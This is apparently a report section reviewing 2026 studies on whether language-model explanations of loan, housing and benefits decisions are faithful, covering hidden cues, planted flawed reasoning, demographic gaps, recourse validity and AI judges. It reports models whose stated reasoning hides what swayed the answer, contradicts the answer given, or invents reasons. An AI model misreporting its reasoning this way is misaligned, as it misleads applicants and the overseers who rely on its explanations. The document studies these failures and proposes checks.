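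The training makes a cue's influence visible but doesn't remove it. In one test question, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model's answer mentioned her opinion and agreed with it, but didn't state that the opinion had influenced the answer. After training, the model wrote that it would normally consider this wrong but would adjust its answer to her view, and then agreed with her. For a regulator this is an improvement, because an influence stated in the text is much easier to find and prohibit.

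The benefits were narrower than the headline result suggests. Hase and Potts scored detection out of 100, combining the cases caught with the false alarms avoided. One model's score rose from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Training on ordinary follow-up questions instead of cues improved predictions by about 2 percentage points. In two of the four tasks, this improvement came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from its reasoning becoming more informative.

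An applicant can rely on a model's explanation if the model reports its reasons correctly, or if its decisions follow the reasons it reports. She might not mind whether the reports or the decisions were changed to achieve this. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for this kind of consistency, and they include both fitting a model's descriptions to its behaviour and fitting its behaviour to its descriptions.

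### Reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer

A chain of thought can also mention all the right facts and still not determine the answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested this in *RFEval* by planting a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. They counted the model as faithful only if it changed its reasoning or answer in response and everything it wrote was consistent. The model could reject the planted argument, but it had to identify the flaw.

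Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because their text was inconsistent. The reasoning often supported one answer, but the model gave another without comment. The success rate was 70% for legal questions but only 24% for programming. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct final answers, lowered the success rate by 10 to 14 percentage points.

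This result doesn't mean that half of all ordinary explanations are false, because the planted arguments weren't the models' own, and a model that silently ignored a bad argument and answered correctly still failed the test. But silent corrections are a problem for anyone who has to explain a decision. If a lender's model argues for approval and then writes "denied", the lender can't use that reasoning to explain the denial to the applicant.

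The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, so there may also be less reasoning to read in future.

### Explanations for different groups

Two people who receive the same decision may not receive equally good explanations. In Veldanda's experiment, the five models each explained 80 decisions about jobs, loans, medical care and legal risk. Each decision had two versions that differed only in a sign of the person's sex, race, age or religion, usually a name, so the experiment produced 400 pairs of explanations.

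On average, explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and contained more separate reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer reasons than those for Christians, though this comparison is based on only 40 pairs. Explanations for racial minorities and white people were almost the same length. The differences for sex and religion were statistically significant, but one or two of the 25 comparisons made would probably reach significance by chance.

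The paper's headline finding, significant disparities on all eight of its measures, is much stronger. However, it is based on the average size of the difference, regardless of which group scored higher. That average is above zero whenever the two texts differ at all, and two names from the same group would also have led to somewhat different texts. The result shows that changing a name changes the wording, but not that one group consistently gets worse explanations.

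Some individual differences were still large. Qwen3 32B occasionally wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Its explanations differed in length by 74 words on average, compared with 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the two models with the largest differences to ignore personal characteristics didn't significantly reduce the differences in length or tone. A lender could avoid the worst cases by choosing another model or requiring a fixed format with the same number of reasons for everyone.

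These differences would matter even if every reason were true, because an applicant who receives one reason has less to check and contest than one who receives four.

### Checking the model's internal activity

Someone with access to a model's internal numbers could look there for the reasons behind a decision and compare them with the model's own explanation. The numbers are hard to read directly, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts them into a long list of concepts, only a few of which are active at once.

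Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used this tool to compare a model's direct answer to a question with its answer after a chain of thought. They identified the concepts that were active both times, removed them from the direct run and measured how much less probable the answer became:

effect = probability of the answer − probability of the answer without the shared concepts

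Removing the shared concepts usually had a much larger effect than removing the same number of other active concepts at random. But removing the most strongly active concepts had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so the shared concepts may have mattered partly because they were strongly active. The amount of overlap between the two runs was also a poor predictor of the effect. Finding the same concepts behind an answer and its explanation therefore doesn't show that those concepts produced the answer.

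Some concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. In a loan decision, such a concept might be the applicant's religion, and a checker could discover it without guessing which sentence to edit. This is only a possibility so far, because Wang and colleagues studied five small open models on school-level maths, science and logic questions, and only in cases where the answer was the same with and without the chain of thought.

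A checker would apply the method to a refused loan by suppressing a concept such as religion and seeing whether the refusal becomes less likely. This requires white-box access to the model, which a lender usually can't give if it rents the model from a provider.

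## Language models explaining decisions made by other systems

In many settings, a language model only writes the explanation, while fixed rules or a scoring model make the decision. These explanations are easier to check than a model's explanation of its own decision, because anyone with access to the deciding system can run it on altered facts and compare the results with the explanation. Such checks show that a person can act on an entirely true explanation and still be refused again.

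### A true reason and a second refusal

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gave Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, the US federal rules for admission to public housing and an invented application from a family. The family's net assets exceeded the $100,000 limit, and it also owned a home it could live in. Under the rules, either fact alone bars admission. The model explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit.

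The explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will still refuse the application because of the home. The question "Would we have got in with lower assets?" has a definite answer, no, and asking it would have exposed the problem.

Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. If D is the decision system and x is the refused application, an explanation has recourse validity when

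D(y) = approve, for at least one y that differs from x only in facts the explanation cites

The person's request has to stay the same. A student who wants one type of grant doesn't get it by applying for another, so the type of grant doesn't count as a fact she can change.

### Why the cited facts must touch every reason

In this context a reason is a smallest possible set of facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other facts are. The family has two reasons, its assets and its home. An explanation is recourse-valid only if it cites at least one fact from every reason, and the argument for this is short:

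1. Suppose the explanation cites nothing from one of the reasons. However the person changes the cited facts, that reason stays intact and guarantees another refusal.
2. Suppose instead that it cites at least one fact from each reason. The facts it doesn't cite then contain no complete reason, so they can't guarantee a refusal.
3. If they can't guarantee a refusal, some values of the cited facts must lead to approval.

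A single reason is therefore enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason. In one of the access rules that Arunkumar V tested, every reason involves the user's role, so any complete reason includes the one fact worth changing. The family's two reasons share no facts, so the letter has to give both.

Under the imaginary lender's formula, the refusal has only one reason in this sense, which is all three facts together. No two of them guarantee a refusal, because the applicant could reach 10 points by changing the third. A letter that names any one fact therefore tells her about a change that would be enough. One fact might not be enough if the lender also refused everyone with an unpaid default and everyone who had been in their job for less than six months. An applicant who failed both of these rules and the points threshold would need a letter that covered all three failures.

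The argument restates a known result about logical explanations. It is useful here because anyone who has the rules can predict, before a language model writes an explanation, when a true reason will fail.

### Testing 20 language models

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs. Four control access to computer systems, and three decide who is eligible for food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. The resulting benchmark contains 420 refusals. For each set of rules, 30 refusals have several reasons and 30 have one. Twenty models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 141,750 explanations. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision.

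The main question was whether a check for true reasons could pick out the explanations that gave recourse. The study measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A perfect check scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

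For the small open models, the check scored 0.93 on refusals with one reason and 0.49 on refusals with several, so it was very good at identifying useful explanations in the first group and worthless in the second. When a refusal has several reasons, mentioning all of them matters more than stating any of them in full. Across all 20 models, explanations of these refusals gave recourse 49% of the time when they stated one reason in full and 48% of the time when they stated none in full.

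On refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models gave recourse in 92–99% of cases, compared with 23–70% for the small open models. Letting four open models reason before they answered raised their rates from 40–77% to 89–99%. Every group of models did worse as the number of reasons grew.

| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
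|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row covers only 34 refusals, and the person would have to change 4.5 facts on average to reverse one. The frontier models ran at low or default reasoning effort. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% on these refusals, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%.

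Refusals with many reasons are also a problem under US credit law. If five separate rules each exclude an applicant, a notice limited to four reasons, as the commentary on Regulation B suggests, won't give her enough information to qualify.

These percentages are not failure rates for real agencies. The programs reduce each set of rules to a few facts with fixed options, and the food assistance rules cover only a person living alone. The applications are random combinations of facts, and most break several rules at once, which may be much rarer among real applicants. The author alone checked the automatic reading of 200 explanations and reached the same verdict on recourse in 95% of them. Where they disagreed, the automatic reading was usually more generous. These limits don't affect the logical argument, which holds for any system where separate rules can each exclude someone.

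### What improved the explanations

Arunkumar V tried asking three small models to state exactly what would need to change, but this made almost no difference. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the share of explanations that gave recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with the most room to improve. The explanations also became longer, and most of the small models cited more facts that were irrelevant to the refusal.

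The best results came from using the decision program to work out the reasons and putting them in the prompt, so that the language model only had to write them down. Three small models that had given recourse in 23–40% of cases then did so in 87–100%. Even a good model can do badly when it is given the refusal but not the rules. Without the rules, Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

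Recourse validity is also a generous standard, because it only requires that some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation recommends a different one. Arunkumar V therefore extracted the changes that explanations proposed and ran the decision program with exactly those changes. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, their advice worked in 8–56% of cases, depending on the model, although 37–95% of the explanations were recourse-valid. The 13 included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna but not the strongest models. Nobody has checked the automatic extraction by hand, so these figures are less certain than the others.

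No advice can help when facts beyond the applicant's control guarantee a refusal, such as a past conviction that bars someone from public housing for life. This was true of 45% of the possible food assistance refusals with several reasons, and 86% of those for public housing. An honest letter would tell the person this, but the study didn't measure whether the models did.

An agency may hesitate to list every reason because, in computer security, a full list of failed access rules can help an intruder probe a system. For benefits decisions, Arunkumar V thinks the case for disclosure is stronger, because applicants lose time and money on each wasted application. A letter that doesn't give every reason should at least say that there are others. The family would then have known not to rely on reducing its assets.

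### Asking an AI judge about the outcome

Companies increasingly use language models to grade the output of other language models. Arunkumar V gave three language models the rules, the case and an explanation, and asked them to rate the explanation from 1 to 5 on several questions. Each model rated 2,800 explanations.

| Judge | Are the reasons true? (AUROC) | Would changing the cited facts work? (AUROC) |
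|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

When asked whether the explanations were true, the judges rated 84–89% of them 4 or 5. Many of those ratings were probably right, since a judge has no grounds to dispute that the family's assets are too high, and the question doesn't cover the second rule. When a judge has to consider what would happen if the family applied again with lower assets, it has to look for any other reason they would be rejected.

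A question about overall quality also worked well when it came straight after the question about outcomes. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality without the outcome question first, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89, so the earlier question had probably directed it to the outcome. Qwen3.8-27B did poorly even with the right question. An agency can learn which judge to trust only by comparing the judges with the decision program on some cases. An agency that has the program could use it to check every letter, and may not need a judge.

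### Turning credit scores into prose

A scoring model usually has no separate rules to list, so lenders can instead calculate how much each feature contributed to a score, often by Shapley's method, and have a language model turn the numbers into sentences. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models need those numbers in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. They trained two credit models on 39,239 loans from the US platform LendingClub and tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 of the loans.

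When the prompt included the ranking of features, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 outputs, changing delinquencies in the past two years to delinquencies in the past two months. Without the ranking, they had to guess which four of the 24 features had mattered most. For the more accurate of the two credit models, they identified 10–23% of the four on average, compared with 17% for random picks. Including two worked examples raised this to 20–38%. A lender that asks a language model for the likely reasons without giving it the attributions would therefore send out letters that are mostly guesswork.

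Geng and colleagues asked only for ranked lists. A prose explanation must also indicate whether each feature helped or hurt, and many of the errors are about this. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models explain 400 unfavourable decisions, including 100 credit refusals based on German data. The prompt gave the applicant's details and the three features with the largest attributions. Another language model extracted the claims from each text, and software compared them with the prompt. A manual check found 94 of 100 extractions fully correct. The table shows how many of the claims about the credit refusals were right.

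| Model | Values of features | Direction of their effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Mistral Large | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Ministral 14B | 92% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 61% | 74% |

Across all four datasets, in 86% of the errors about direction, the explanation gave a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the German data, having no checking account, unknown savings or a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly. The model seems to have written what a bank would normally say, and a reader with ordinary ideas about banks would believe it.

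Sometimes nothing in the prompt seemed to justify the decision, and the weaker models made something up. Two of them mentioned past difficulties when writing to students who had never failed a class.

The errors were also more common for women than for men. GPT-4o mini tended to list the checking account first regardless of the attributions. The checking account was the top feature for fewer women than men, so the model named the right top feature for 65% of women and 90% of men. Hiding the applicant's sex wouldn't fix this, because the error depends on the checking account.

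Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different problem when explaining hypothetical law school rejections. The explanations for 38% of non-white applicants, but only 12% of white ones, included an assurance that race or gender had played no part. Explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with this assurance mentioned fewer of the applicant's other details. Non-white applicants therefore got less explanation, apparently because of an attempt to reassure them.

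### Checking the text after the model has written it

A lender's instructions to a language model don't guarantee an accurate explanation. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) followed the usual advice by giving the language model only the main features, stating whether each raised or lowered the risk, and turning off random sampling. In their example, an applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the scoring model predicted a 94% chance of default. The explanation listed the applicant's age, income, venture and housing as reasons for the high risk. According to the attributions, age, income and venture had lowered the risk. The explanation omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor.

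This is one case, and the text came from Phi-2, a very small model from 2023, so it gives no idea of how often such errors occur. It does show that clear instructions can fail completely. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks:

- every feature in the text was in the list the model received
- the text gives the right direction for each of them
- the text mentions the most important one

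Any of the three would have blocked this letter, and the lender could then have sent a standard form instead.

A lender can also return the errors to the model for correction. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tested this on 100 texts about five datasets, including one on German credit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted each text's claims, a simple program compared them with the attributions, and Claude rewrote the text. The number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. The same extractor guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so these figures exclude any errors it missed. Versions of the system that also asked for smoother prose got the order of importance wrong more often in four of the five datasets.

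*A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) proposes using a second language model to accept the text or send it back. Because the wording of the question mattered so much for AI judges, having ordinary software do the comparison seems safer when the claims are simple enough.

### Faithful to the attributions or to the decision

All of these checks compare the text with the attributions. He and Martens state that this assumes the attributions are faithful to the scoring model. If they aren't, even a perfect translation will repeat their mistakes. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models for which even exactly calculated SHAP scores are misleading about which features matter.

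Correct attributions can also leave out information the applicant needs. When the imaginary lender compared its applicant with a borderline profile that included a missed payment, her own missed payment got an attribution of 0. A letter based on those attributions would pass all the checks but name only her income and short credit history. It would give her no reason to look for a mistake in her payment record, even though she would have got the loan without the missed payment.

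Pratama and Tseng found a similar gap in their own system. The record of past defaults ranked 16th of 17 features, although defaults are normally a strong sign of risk. They say this is because another feature, the loan grade, already reflects the borrower's history. A letter based on these attributions would name the grade but not the defaults behind it. It would describe the scoring model accurately, but the applicant would not learn which part of her record led to the refusal.

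To find such gaps, the lender has to compare the text with the decision system, as Arunkumar V did by running the advice through the rules. The lender can test the claim "Without the missed payment you would have got the loan" by running the scoring model once. "Your income counted most" is hard to test because the answer depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.
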